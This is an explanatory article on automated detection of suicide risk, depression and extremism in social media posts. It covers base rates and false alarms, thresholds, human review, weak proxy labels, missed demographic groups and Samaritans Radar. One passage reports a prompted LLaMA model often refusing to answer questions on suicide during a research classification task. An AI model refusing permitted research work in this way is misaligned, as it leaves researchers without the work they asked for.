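# Automated detection of extremist intent and mental-health risk in social media posts: false alarms, missed cases and civil liberties

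## How a post becomes an alert, and why rare events produce false alarms

Automated risk detection on social media uses software to pick out, from very large numbers of posts, the few that may come from someone in danger or someone dangerous. Social media companies, charities, schools, police forces and immigration authorities all use it. Some systems look for signs of suicide risk or depression, others for harassment, and others for support of terrorism or plans for an attack. Most rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. After an alert, a platform may hide the post or show its author a helpline number, a school may phone a parent, and police may visit the author at home.

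These systems make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert about a post or person without the intent or risk the system is meant to detect, and it can lead to a police visit, detention in hospital, an arrest or the loss of a visa. A missed case is a real case that raises no alert, or whose alert leads to no action, and it can end in a death. Adjusting a given system to make fewer errors of one kind usually leads to more of the other. When real cases are rare, as suicides and attacks are, most alerts can be false even if the system is very accurate.

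### From post to alert

Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes "I can't do this anymore" on a help forum. A detection system first has to collect the post. A platform holds everything its users write, often along with their account histories and other users' reports. A charity or government agency outside the platform usually sees only what is public.

The developers also need labelled examples to compare the post with. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) built a set for De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch help forum for 12- to 18-year-olds, from posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal thoughts". Two annotators first labelled 100 posts by the criteria of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical questionnaire. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed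 the posts on which they differed, and one of them then labelled the rest alone.

A classifier trained on annotated posts learns to judge them as the annotators did. Where they misjudged an author, it tends to make the same mistake, and testing won't reveal these mistakes because the test labels come from the same annotators. Annotation is also slow, so many developers use a proxy label, an easily collected substitute for the truth, such as membership of a support forum in place of a diagnosis.

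The classifier is a program that scores a post or an account by how closely it resembles the labelled examples. The teenager's post might score 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system raises an alert if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In many systems the alert then goes to human review, where a person checks it before anyone acts. The action may range from an automatic message listing helplines to a welfare check, a visit by police or other responders to someone who may be in danger.

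### Four ways of computing the score

A keyword list is the oldest method. The program raises an alert if a post contains a listed word or phrase, or computes a score by counting how many it contains. *Early Warning?* (Pelzer, 2020) describes an elaborate version, the Profile Risk Assessment Tool, which uses dictionaries of words to compute 30 variables from a person's writing and compares the result with a profile of lone attackers. Lists are inexpensive, and anyone can inspect them. But a list can flag "this homework makes me want to kill myself" and miss a goodbye that uses none of the listed words. Even the tags that people chose for their own posts were an imperfect guide on the Dutch forum. Of the 707 posts that Blum and colleagues retrieved by tag, 138 contained no suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the author's part.

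Word-weight models replace the yes-or-no word list with a weight for every word. Training raises the weight of words that are more common in real cases than in other posts and lowers the weight of the rest. To score a new post, the program adds up the weights of its words and converts the sum into a probability. This mostly discards word order, so "I want to die, I don't want help" and "I don't want to die, I want help" get the same score. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested such a model on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a crisis forum on Reddit, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. It put 57% of posts in the right level, the second-best result among the methods they tried. But overall accuracy can look good even when a model ignores rare categories, and this one never chose the rarest level, passive suicidal thoughts, which had only 54 posts.

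Fine-tuned language models start from a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. The network represents each word by numbers that depend on the words around it, so negation and word order affect those numbers. Developers then train the network further on their own labelled posts to output a score for the category they want. Blum and colleagues did this with LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their tuned model detected 91% of the suicidal posts in their test data, and 92% of the posts it flagged were suicidal.

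Prompted large language models need no labelled posts for training. The operator writes a plain-language description of what counts as a case, and the model returns a label or a score for each post. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), a study of depression on Reddit, names this as the models' main practical advantage. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model for this use. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text and can revise the policy without retraining the model.

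Studies disagree on whether prompting or training a language model works better. On the Dutch forum, LLaMA-3-8B, prompted without further training, found at best 34% of suicidal posts, partly because it often refused to answer questions on the subject. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning often beat prompting, again with small models. Krishnan and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. Their best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.562 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and counts all four severity levels equally. Their best trained model scored 0.487. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because there were few posts to train on, the researchers trained only a final layer on top of the network, and the psychiatrist who wrote the prompt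 also wrote the labels. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better than its prompted model. A developer with few labels is probably better off with a strong prompted model, and one with a great many should at least test a dedicated classifier.

### What the post says, how its author is, what its author will do

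A score can stand for a claim about a post, its author's state of mind, or the author's future actions. Anyone who has the text can check the claim "This post contains a threat." For "The author is suicidal," the text is only evidence. "The author will attack someone" is a prediction, and even the author may not yet know whether it is true. Reports of a system's accuracy often present results about posts as if they were results about the people who wrote them.

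Krishnan and colleagues separate the harmfulness of content, which concerns publishers, from the risk to its author, which concerns clinicians. Commercial moderation tools target harmful content. A post offering advice to a suicidal stranger and a post by someone who has a date and a method may both mention suicide, but they need quite different responses. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels are one psychiatrist's judgments of single posts, made without interviews, histories or outcomes, and do not measure suicide risk.

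In the Dutch study, a much smaller share of alerts was correct when the task changed from detecting suicidal posts to predicting them. The detection model's alerts were correct 92% of the time. Blum and colleagues then built a second model to predict from a user's earlier activity whether that user would later write a suicidal post. It caught 71% of the users who did, but only 10% of its alerts were correct. Prediction was harder, and the cases were also scarcer. About 4% of users (284 of 7,540) later wrote such a post, whereas 28% of the posts in the detection data were suicidal. The second model was also predicting posts that the first model had identified as suicidal, not suicide attempts or deaths.

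The gap between words and acts is even wider for violence. Pelzer argues that an analyst has to investigate a person offline to tell whether a threat is real or just radical talk.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Every decision to raise or not raise an alert falls into one of four cells.

| | Real case | Not a real case |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Missed case | Correctly left alone |

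Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags (the left column). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone (the right column). The base rate is how common real cases are among everyone screened. None of these is the figure that matters most to somebody holding an alert, which is the positive predictive value: the share of alerts that are correct. Computer scientists call it precision, and they call sensitivity recall. It follows from the other measures by Bayes' theorem:

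positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On a platform with 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are real cases, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 900 of the real cases. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,000 users, which is 99,990 people. Improving the specificity to 99.9% would remove nine-tenths of these false alarms, but most alerts would still be wrong.

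| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 8.3% |

American courts use tools to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how accurate those tools would have to be, and the same mathematics applies to classifiers of social media posts. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate among non-cases, so it measures how many times more likely the system is to flag a real case than a non-case. For half of all alerts to be correct, this ratio has to equal the number of non-cases per real case. That is 19 to 1 at a base rate of 5%, 99 to 1 at 1%, and 9,999 to 1 on the imaginary platform. To reach that last ratio with 90% sensitivity, the classifier could raise only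 one false alarm for about every 11,000 people who were not cases.

People who answer urgent alerts need to know about the next few hours, but predictions over shorter periods produce more false alarms for each correct one. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, point out that a suicide is far less likely within a day than within a year, so the base rate is lower. For patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospital, they calculate about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over one year and about 4,600 over one day, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity for both.

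Researchers often report a different figure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has an AUC of about 0.995, even though 99 of its 100 alerts are wrong. Recalibration, which rescales the scores to match observed frequencies, doesn't solve this problem. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the available trade-offs between correct alerts and false alarms unchanged.

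The composition of a test sample can hide the problem altogether. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, note that many studies use half cases and half non-cases, an artificial base rate of 50%. The Dutch detection data, at 28%, were milder but still far from everyday traffic. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-suicidal posts. With those same error rates on a platform where one post in 1,000 is suicidal, the share of correct alerts would drop from 92% to about 3%. (The real figure could differ in either direction, since the test set contained both unusually hard and unusually easy non-cases.)

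Company error reports can mislead in a similar way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same errors on Facebook and Instagram as about one in ten removals and as less than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both are correct, but if Meta removed few posts, the second figure would stay small however careless the removals were. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that by mid-2026 about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. Those rates are far above 0.9%, but Meta was judging posts against its own written rules and could leave doubtful ones up. They also don't measure how many violations Meta missed.

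### Where to put the threshold

The operator can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people once they accumulate enough suspicious markers. As the required number of markers rises, the system at first flags far fewer innocent people and misses few real cases. Past a certain point, the number of missed cases starts to rise quickly too.

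To choose a point on that curve, the operator has to say how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a post is a real case, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed case. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. The alert is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

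and rearranging gives the rule:

flag when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula for the alert threshold. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Somebody who cares that much about misses should accept alerts that are wrong 99 times out of 100, so a low share of correct alerts does not by itself prove that a system is bad.

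The rule also shows when a system does more harm than good. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed case as 99, switching off the first classifier in the table would miss all 1,000 cases and cause 99,000 units of harm. Running it causes 99,990 units from false alarms and 9,900 from the 100 missed cases, a higher total of 109,890. With 99.9% specificity, the total falls to 19,899, and on those numbers the system is well worth having.

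The p in the rule has to be a true probability, and a raw score often isn't one. Blum and colleagues got their best predictions by training on equal numbers of cases and non-cases. A score of 0.9 from a model trained that way means a 90% probability only if half of all people are cases. On the imaginary platform, where one user in 10,000 is a case, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate turns 0.9 into a probability of about 0.09%. A user would need a raw score above 0.99 to reach the 1% threshold.

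A harder problem is that false alarms and missed cases can harm different people. Doctors use the same rule for individual patients. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. He chooses that ratio himself, and either harm would fall on him. On a social media platform, a false alarm may send police to one person's home needlessly, while a correct alert might save someone else's life, and neither person chose the threshold. Among people whose risk is exactly at the 1% threshold, 99 are not in danger for every one who is, and adding up the harm to those 99 doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose it on them.

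The weight given to a missed alert should reflect only the harm that intervening would have prevented, not the whole value of a life. If acting averts the harm in one real case out of ten, the ratio of 99 to 1 falls to 9.9 to 1 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Elkan covers the extreme case, in which acting on real cases leaves them no better off than ignoring them. If false alarms then do any harm, the best policy is never to flag.

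The same classifier can therefore be acceptable for one purpose and indefensible for another. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a defence of such tools in medicine, cites an American analysis in which safety planning and a telephone call would be cost-effective even if only 0.8% of alerts correctly predicted a suicide attempt. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the figure was 1.7%. Both are forms of care that a health service offers to patients, and the analysis does not cover sending police to a stranger's home.

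Many operators never estimate the harm from false alarms and missed cases. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems compare cut-offs, such as the top 1% or 5% of scores, and choose one partly based on how many patients their staff can handle.

Meta is a rare public example of a large operator changing its thresholds. It estimated that one to two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it then required more confidence before removing a post, switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review, and mistakes in the United States fell by half. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to these changes. The increase looks small, but Meta changed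 several things at once, so the effect of the thresholds alone is unclear, and the average does not show how serious the extra missed posts were.

### What a human reviewer can add

Human review is a second test that can remove many false alarms. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases that reach them and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. On the imaginary platform with 99% specificity, 810 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones would remain, and the share of correct alerts would rise from 0.9% to 14%. Reviewers are well placed to identify song lyrics, jokes, quotations and posts by people worried about a friend. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of volunteer moderators on Reddit, found that moderators discover the automatic filter's mistakes mainly in their review queue, and that they often need more information than the report contains.

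But reviewers only see what the system flagged. In this example, they never see the 100 cases it missed, and they wrongly dismiss another 90. They also can't learn from a post what it doesn't contain. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of clinicians who predicted which of their own patients would injure themselves after leaving hospital. About 80% of the patients they rated as high risk did not injure themselves, and 70% of those who did had been rated as no risk. A moderator with one post and a few minutes has much less to go on than clinicians who had met their patients, so review is better at correcting misreadings of a text than at forecasting what its author will do.

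The volume of alerts further weakens human review. The imaginary platform's reviewers would see one real case per 112 alerts, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that indiscriminate flagging causes alarm fatigue, in which people stop giving each alert proper attention. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, and trust the machine too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

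The reviewer may also be another program. Meta said in 2025 that it was using large language models to take posts out of its review queues when the models were highly confident that they broke no rule. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that such models have replaced half of all requests for human review. Software can keep up with the volume and doesn't get tired. But the gain in the worked example depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first, and two language models trained on similar text may well misread the same post in the same way.

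## Predicting depression and suicide risk from posts: what the studies found

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to measure how much people's posts reveal about their mental health. They usually find out who is depressed or suicidal from another source, such as a questionnaire, and then test whether a program can pick out the same people from their posts. The programs nearly always do better than chance, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers decided who counted as depressed or suicidal.

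### Depression

In 2013, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues ran an early test of whether Twitter posts could predict depression, using people's answers to a depression survey as labels. Among other things, they found that depressed users were more likely to tweet at night. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used diagnoses as labels instead. The researchers asked patients at an American emergency department for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. Of the 683 patients studied, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared each of them with about five patients who had none, using only posts written before the date of the diagnosis.

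Their model used the frequencies of words, two-word phrases and 200 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Its AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. The hours and days at which people posted were almost useless as predictors (AUC 0.54), despite the earlier result from Twitter. For the 307 patients who had written enough, posts from the six months just before diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. The AUC fell to 0.62 with posts from three to nine months before diagnosis, so an early warning is possible but weak.

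Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that screening questionnaires do about as well as their Facebook model when researchers check them against medical records. This comparison is limited because doctors often miss depression. If a questionnaire or a Facebook model correctly identifies a depressed person whom no doctor has diagnosed, it is counted as a false alarm. A recorded diagnosis is more reliable than most labels in this field, but it is still a proxy for depression. The questionnaire figures also came from a separate study of 1,551 elderly people.

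A useful model also has to predict better than an operator could without reading any posts. In *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression on Facebook, predictions from language had a correlation of 0.31 with people's depression scores, compared with 0.25 for predictions from age and gender alone and 0.32 for predictions from both. Squaring these correlations shows that age and gender account for about 6% of the variation in depression scores, and that adding language raises this to about 10%. Eichstaedt and colleagues found language more predictive, and adding demographic information did not improve their model.

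Depressed patients wrote more about tears and loneliness, and they used "I", "me" and "my" more often. But one of the strongest signals of depression was a topic containing "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, a study of 999 patients, adding the language of Facebook posts to demographic data improved predictions for 18 of 21 categories of disease, and diabetes was among the easiest to predict. A depression model may therefore be partly detecting poor physical health. If so, someone who writes a lot about a chronic illness is more likely to set off a false alarm.

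### Suicide risk

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants filled in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale about themselves, whereas Blum and colleagues' annotators had applied it to other people's posts. The final dataset had 83,292 posts by 1,002 users. Of these users, 361 reported at least passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, and 132 of the 361 also reported a method, an intention or a plan.

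The researchers built two neural networks. The first predicted suicide risk directly from posts and did poorly, with an AUC of 0.62 for any risk and 0.63 for high risk. The second used the posts to predict personality traits, then problems such as loneliness and excessive worry, then depression and anxiety, and finally suicide risk. Its training data included the users' questionnaire scores for each step, but in the test it received only their posts. Its AUC was 0.75 for any risk and 0.70 for high risk.

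Hardly any of this came from explicit statements about suicide. Ophir and colleagues took the 33 at-risk users whom the second model had correctly identified in one test and searched their posts for forms of "suicide", "kill" and "die". Only one of the 72 uses they found was directly related to suicide. The others were remarks like "my back is killing me". A keyword list would have missed almost all of these people and flagged the few it caught for the wrong reasons.

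Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*, tested whether their program, SAIPH, could use people's earlier tweets to identify those who later tweeted about having suicidal thoughts. Neural networks score each tweet for stress, hopelessness, loneliness and other states associated with suicide, and another model combines the scores. In a test on 277 cases and 2,961 controls, the AUC was 0.88. Sensitivity was 80% and specificity 79% at the threshold that best balanced them.

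That result depends partly on people who tweeted about suicide repeatedly, for whom the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for people who had done so once. Roy and colleagues discarded tweets from the week after each earlier mention, but they acknowledge that traces of those mentions may have remained. The 0.80 figure is more relevant to an early-warning system, which needs to identify people before they first mention suicide.

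SAIPH was also better at identifying who was at risk than when. Its AUC stayed at 0.75 or more whether the tweets came from just before the suicidal tweet or from four months earlier. To predict timing, the researchers counted how often someone's scores exceeded a threshold set for that person. A peak in this count was associated with about seven times the usual odds of a suicidal tweet in the next ten days. They found similar peaks about 20 days before the deaths of a handful of celebrities, a suggestive result but one based on far too few cases to rely on.

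Roy and colleagues acknowledge that predicting whether someone will tweet about suicide is quite different from predicting suicide. They estimate that if 10% of people have suicidal thoughts, SAIPH would raise 2.4 false alarms for every correct alert. For suicide attempts, which are rarer, they estimate about 53 false alarms per correct alert.

Members of the same group later compared SAIPH's scores with answers to a survey question about suicidal thoughts from 159 students and 307 other adults (Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media*). The association was moderate and clearer among people who tweeted more. However, few participants reported serious suicidal thoughts, and the researchers tried many time windows without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely.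 The scores were also associated with perceived stress but not with depression or anxiety, so SAIPH may largely be measuring how stressed people sound.

### Finding posts about suicide

Other developers have tried the easier task of finding posts in which people say that they are or have been suicidal. Zuromski, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, did this for RallyPoint, a social network for American military personnel. They used keyword rules to select the posts most likely to mention suicidal thoughts from a set of 5.3 million, and people then labelled about 8,000 of those selected. The best classifier was a fine-tuned language model that also used information such as a post's tags and its author's standing on the site. In the test, it found 94 of 110 suicidal posts (85%) and wrongly flagged 52 of 1,169 others (4%), so 64% of its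 alerts were correct.

Suicidal posts made up 9% of that test set and would be much rarer on the whole site, which would lower the share of correct alerts. But the test contained an unusual number of hard cases, such as posts about depression or post-traumatic stress that didn't mention suicidal thoughts, which are harder to rule out than an ordinary post about the Battle of Iwo Jima. Zuromski and colleagues say the system still needs a trial on live posts.

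The RallyPoint label covered any personal experience of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so a veteran recalling an attempt in adolescence got the same label as someone planning an attempt that night. Of the suicidal posts, 91% were comments on other people's posts and only 4% were status updates, so a program that read only status updates would have missed nearly all of them.

Among teenagers, the main difficulty is exaggeration. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) studied private Instagram conversations donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned language model, distinguished messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers removed the obvious keywords, which shows that much of the first result depended on those words.

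The harder task was to decide whether a message was about the writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts, about somebody else's, or just hyperbole. DistilBERT classified 89% of messages correctly overall, but it identified only 73% of the genuine personal disclosures, or 79% when it was also given the surrounding 15 to 20 messages. Of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues list, 39 were real disclosures classified as exaggeration and 15 were exaggerations classified as disclosures. Public complaints about such systems tend to involve the second kind of error, which was less than half as common here.

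Context raised sensitivity by six percentage points, because friends often know whether someone is joking. In one conversation, the model classified a statement about wanting to die as hyperbole until it was also given the messages in which a friend pleaded with the writer not to do it. But a system that uses this kind of evidence also has to process the friend's private messages, which greatly widens surveillance.

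Large language models may well get better at reading such exchanges, but current tests are a limited measure of how well they do it. Even a perfect score on the r/SuicideWatch posts that Krishnan and colleagues used would have shown only that a model agreed with one psychiatrist. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, people answer questions about their mental state in their own words, and a language model scores the answers. People posting on social media aren't answering such questions, so good results with this method may not carry over to their posts.

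### What the labels measure

García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 studies of models that use psychological information. Eleven reported an AUC, and the AUCs varied by label.

| What counted as a case | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | 117 Weibo users who had mentioned suicide | 0.61 |
| Questionnaire score | 1,002 Facebook users (Ophir and colleagues) | 0.62–0.75 |
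| Questionnaire score | Images from 841 users | 0.72 |
| Survey answers | 975 women and girls | 0.74 |
| Answer to a direct question | 47 young people with past suicidal thoughts | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 142 Instagram users | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | Two groups of Twitter users (Kaminsky and colleagues) | 0.71–0.87 |
| Tweets about suicidal thoughts | 277 cases and 2,961 controls (Roy and colleagues) | 0.88 |
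| Ready-made labels in research datasets | 17,200 posts | 0.94 |
| Ready-made labels in a research dataset | 638 users | 0.95 |
| Ready-made labels, about half suicidal | 57,306 texts | 0.995 |

In the first seven rows, the researchers asked people about their own state of mind, while in the last four the label came from something written online. Every figure in the first group is below the lowest figure in the second. The studies also differ in other ways, including sample size and method, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues, 2016) looks like an exception because it reported 92% accuracy against questionnaires. But it had only 135 participants, and overall accuracy can be high even when results on the rare cases are poor.

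The gap is to be expected because, when an annotator decides who is suicidal by reading the posts, the posts contain all the evidence needed to reproduce the decision. Somebody who hides their suicidal thoughts is counted as a non-case. Ophir and colleagues made this objection in 2020, and added that many datasets come from forums such as r/SuicideWatch, where people write quite differently from how they write on an ordinary Facebook page.

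Forum membership can be an especially misleading proxy for suicide risk. *The Role of New Technologies to Prevent Suicide in Adolescence* describes a project that drew its posts from r/SuicideWatch, from forums on depression and anxiety, and from ShowerThoughts, a forum for amusing everyday observations. If a developer labelled r/SuicideWatch posts suicidal and ShowerThoughts posts not suicidal, a classifier could score very well by learning to distinguish pleas for help from amusing remarks. It might still be useless for telling which of two unhappy people is in danger.

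Two teams have directly tested whether models trained on convenient data work elsewhere. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala and colleagues trained schizophrenia classifiers on several proxy labels, including people's own statements online that they had the illness. The classifiers did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis. In 2020, Harrigian and colleagues trained depression classifiers on one Twitter or Reddit dataset and tested them on others, and performance often dropped. An operator who buys a classifier with a high AUC should assume that it will do worse on the operator's own users until a test shows otherwise.

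Clinical labels don't guarantee a realistic test. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* reports that algorithms could identify people with clinically confirmed schizophrenia spectrum disorders and mood disorders from Facebook activity more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. But the comparison group was healthy volunteers, and a real screening system would also have to assess people who are grieving, overworked or physically ill.

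Some researchers have trained models on posts by people who attempted suicide and later wrote about it or donated their data. These labels at least refer to a suicide attempt, but the data leave out people who never mentioned their attempt and nearly all those who died.

García-Martínez and colleagues judged 13 of the 18 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and the other five to be at unclear risk. Common faults were small samples, too little separation between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it, and no test on an independent group. They also had serious doubts about whether the results of 14 of the studies apply to ordinary users. The field's performance figures are probably too high in general, and the highest are the least trustworthy.

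### Whom the models miss

A single AUC can also hide that a model works for some people and not for others. In 2024 Rai and colleagues compared the Facebook language of Black and white Americans with their scores on a depression questionnaire. The more depressed white participants were, the more they used words like "I" and "me", but there was no such relationship among Black participants. Models that predicted depression fairly well for white people did poorly for Black people, even when they were trained only on posts by Black people.

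First-person pronouns are among the best-known markers of depression and were among the strongest in the study by Eichstaedt and colleagues. The researchers adjusted that result for race, but this only removes average differences between groups and doesn't test whether the marker works within each group.

If depressed Black users don't write in the way the model expects, their scores stay low and the system misses them. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 1,000 depressed users, 800 white and 200 Black, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 70% for white users and 30% for Black users. It finds 560 white users and 60 Black users. An operator who sees only the overall sensitivity of 62% might find it tolerable, without knowing that the system missed 140 of the 200 depressed Black users. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but if depressed and non-depressed Black users have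 nearly the same scores, it would mostly add false alarms.

The result from models trained only on Black users' posts suggests that adding training data from the neglected group, the usual remedy for this sort of bias, may not be enough. Rai and colleagues studied depression, not suicide risk, so a system that looks for explicit statements may not fail in the same way. Developers have to check whether it does, but often they can't. Zuromski and colleagues had too few suicidal posts to analyse any demographic group separately, and only eight of the 18 studies in the 2026 review directly reported basic demographic information.

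Where those studies reported gender, women made up between 63% and 100% of the participants, although men are considerably more likely to die by suicide. RallyPoint is unusual because 86% of the users in its sample were men. SAIPH became less accurate as users' estimated age rose from 20 to 45.

The largest group of missed cases may be people who post little or nothing. After removing suspicious and inattentive participants, Ophir and colleagues had 1,985 left. They then excluded 335 who had written no Facebook posts and another 648 who had written fewer than ten in a year. The reported AUC therefore applies to only about half of the people who properly completed the study. In one of the surveys that Kaminsky and colleagues used, only 307 of 4,298 participants had Twitter data and agreed to share it. A system that relies on posts misses every at-risk person who doesn't write any, and withdrawal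 from other people can itself be a sign of danger.

### Whether a weak predictor can still be useful

Suicide prediction has a longer and better-documented history in medicine. Health records contain diagnoses, prescriptions and previous attempts, and researchers can often find out who later died. Even so, a 2019 review by Belsher and colleagues found that models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients reasonably well, but that very few of the patients they flagged went on to die by suicide. In 2025, Spittal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about machine learning, and judged it too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. Predictions based on a few dozen Facebook posts are unlikely to be more accurate than those based on health records.

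Posts do have the advantage of reaching people who aren't getting care. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of American soldiers who died by suicide. Only about a quarter had seen a mental health professional in the month before they died, and nobody had documented a suicide risk for about 85% of those who had. A weak signal about someone no clinician is seeing may be more useful than a slightly stronger one about a patient already in treatment.

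The main reply to Belsher and colleagues is that a low share of correct alerts matters less if the response is cheap and harmless. Kessler, an epidemiologist who has built suicide prediction models for the US military, has argued along these lines, and Zuromski and colleagues apply the argument to RallyPoint. Their system shows flagged users material that encourages them to contact a crisis line. Users who don't need it can scroll past, but a missed post could come from someone about to die, so Zuromski and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. They add that a developer may want to make the opposite choice, accepting more missed cases to reduce false alarms, if the response is hospitalisation or a welfare check.

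This argument has merit, but if the message has no drawbacks, the platform doesn't need a classifier, because it could show the message to everyone and miss no one. Targeting makes sense only if showing the message to everyone has some drawback, such as users learning to ignore it, and then each false alarm has a small drawback too. Spittal and colleagues recommend a universal approach to hospital care for self-harm, in which every patient receives assessment and aftercare without selection by an algorithm.

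The response to a detected post also has to work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, tested whether it was feasible and acceptable in China to find people with suicidal thoughts on a microblogging site and send them direct messages. Acceptability does not show that the messages reduce suicide attempts. Kaminsky and colleagues looked at 471 suicidal tweets and found that the users' SAIPH scores fell over the next three weeks if somebody had replied within 72 hours, with no significant change otherwise. But the replies were not assigned at random, and people who get replies may simply have more friends. By the last week the two groups' average scores were 0.72 and 0.74, a small difference on a scale that may mostly reflect stress.

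Finally, the record of an alert can harm the person flagged, even when the response itself does not. Zuromski and colleagues note that disclosing suicidal thoughts can affect a service member's security clearance or access to weapons, and that this already discourages some from seeking treatment. For a soldier on RallyPoint, a false alarm is trivial if it only produces a link to a crisis line. If a commander could see the alert, it might end the soldier's career, and others who heard about it would have a good reason to stop posting.

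## Samaritans Radar and China's Tree Hole Rescue: watching public posts without consent

Many of the researchers discussed in the previous section asked people for permission before reading their posts. Samaritans Radar in Britain and Tree Hole Rescue in China both scanned public posts for signs of suicide risk without the writers' consent. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days of protest. Tree Hole Rescue began in 2018, and its organisers credit it with preventing thousands of suicides.

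### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its telephone helpline, launched Radar, a free Twitter application, on 29 October 2014. Anyone could activate it in two steps. It then scanned the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed, looking for set phrases such as "help me", "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on giving support. Samaritans now acknowledges that it did not notify the people it monitored or ask for their consent.

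Samaritans Radar was meant to give people a second chance to see a friend's worrying tweet. In its launch statement, Samaritans (2014) cited a study that found that American states with higher rates of at-risk tweets also tended to have higher suicide rates. This association between states doesn't show that the person who wrote any particular tweet is in danger.

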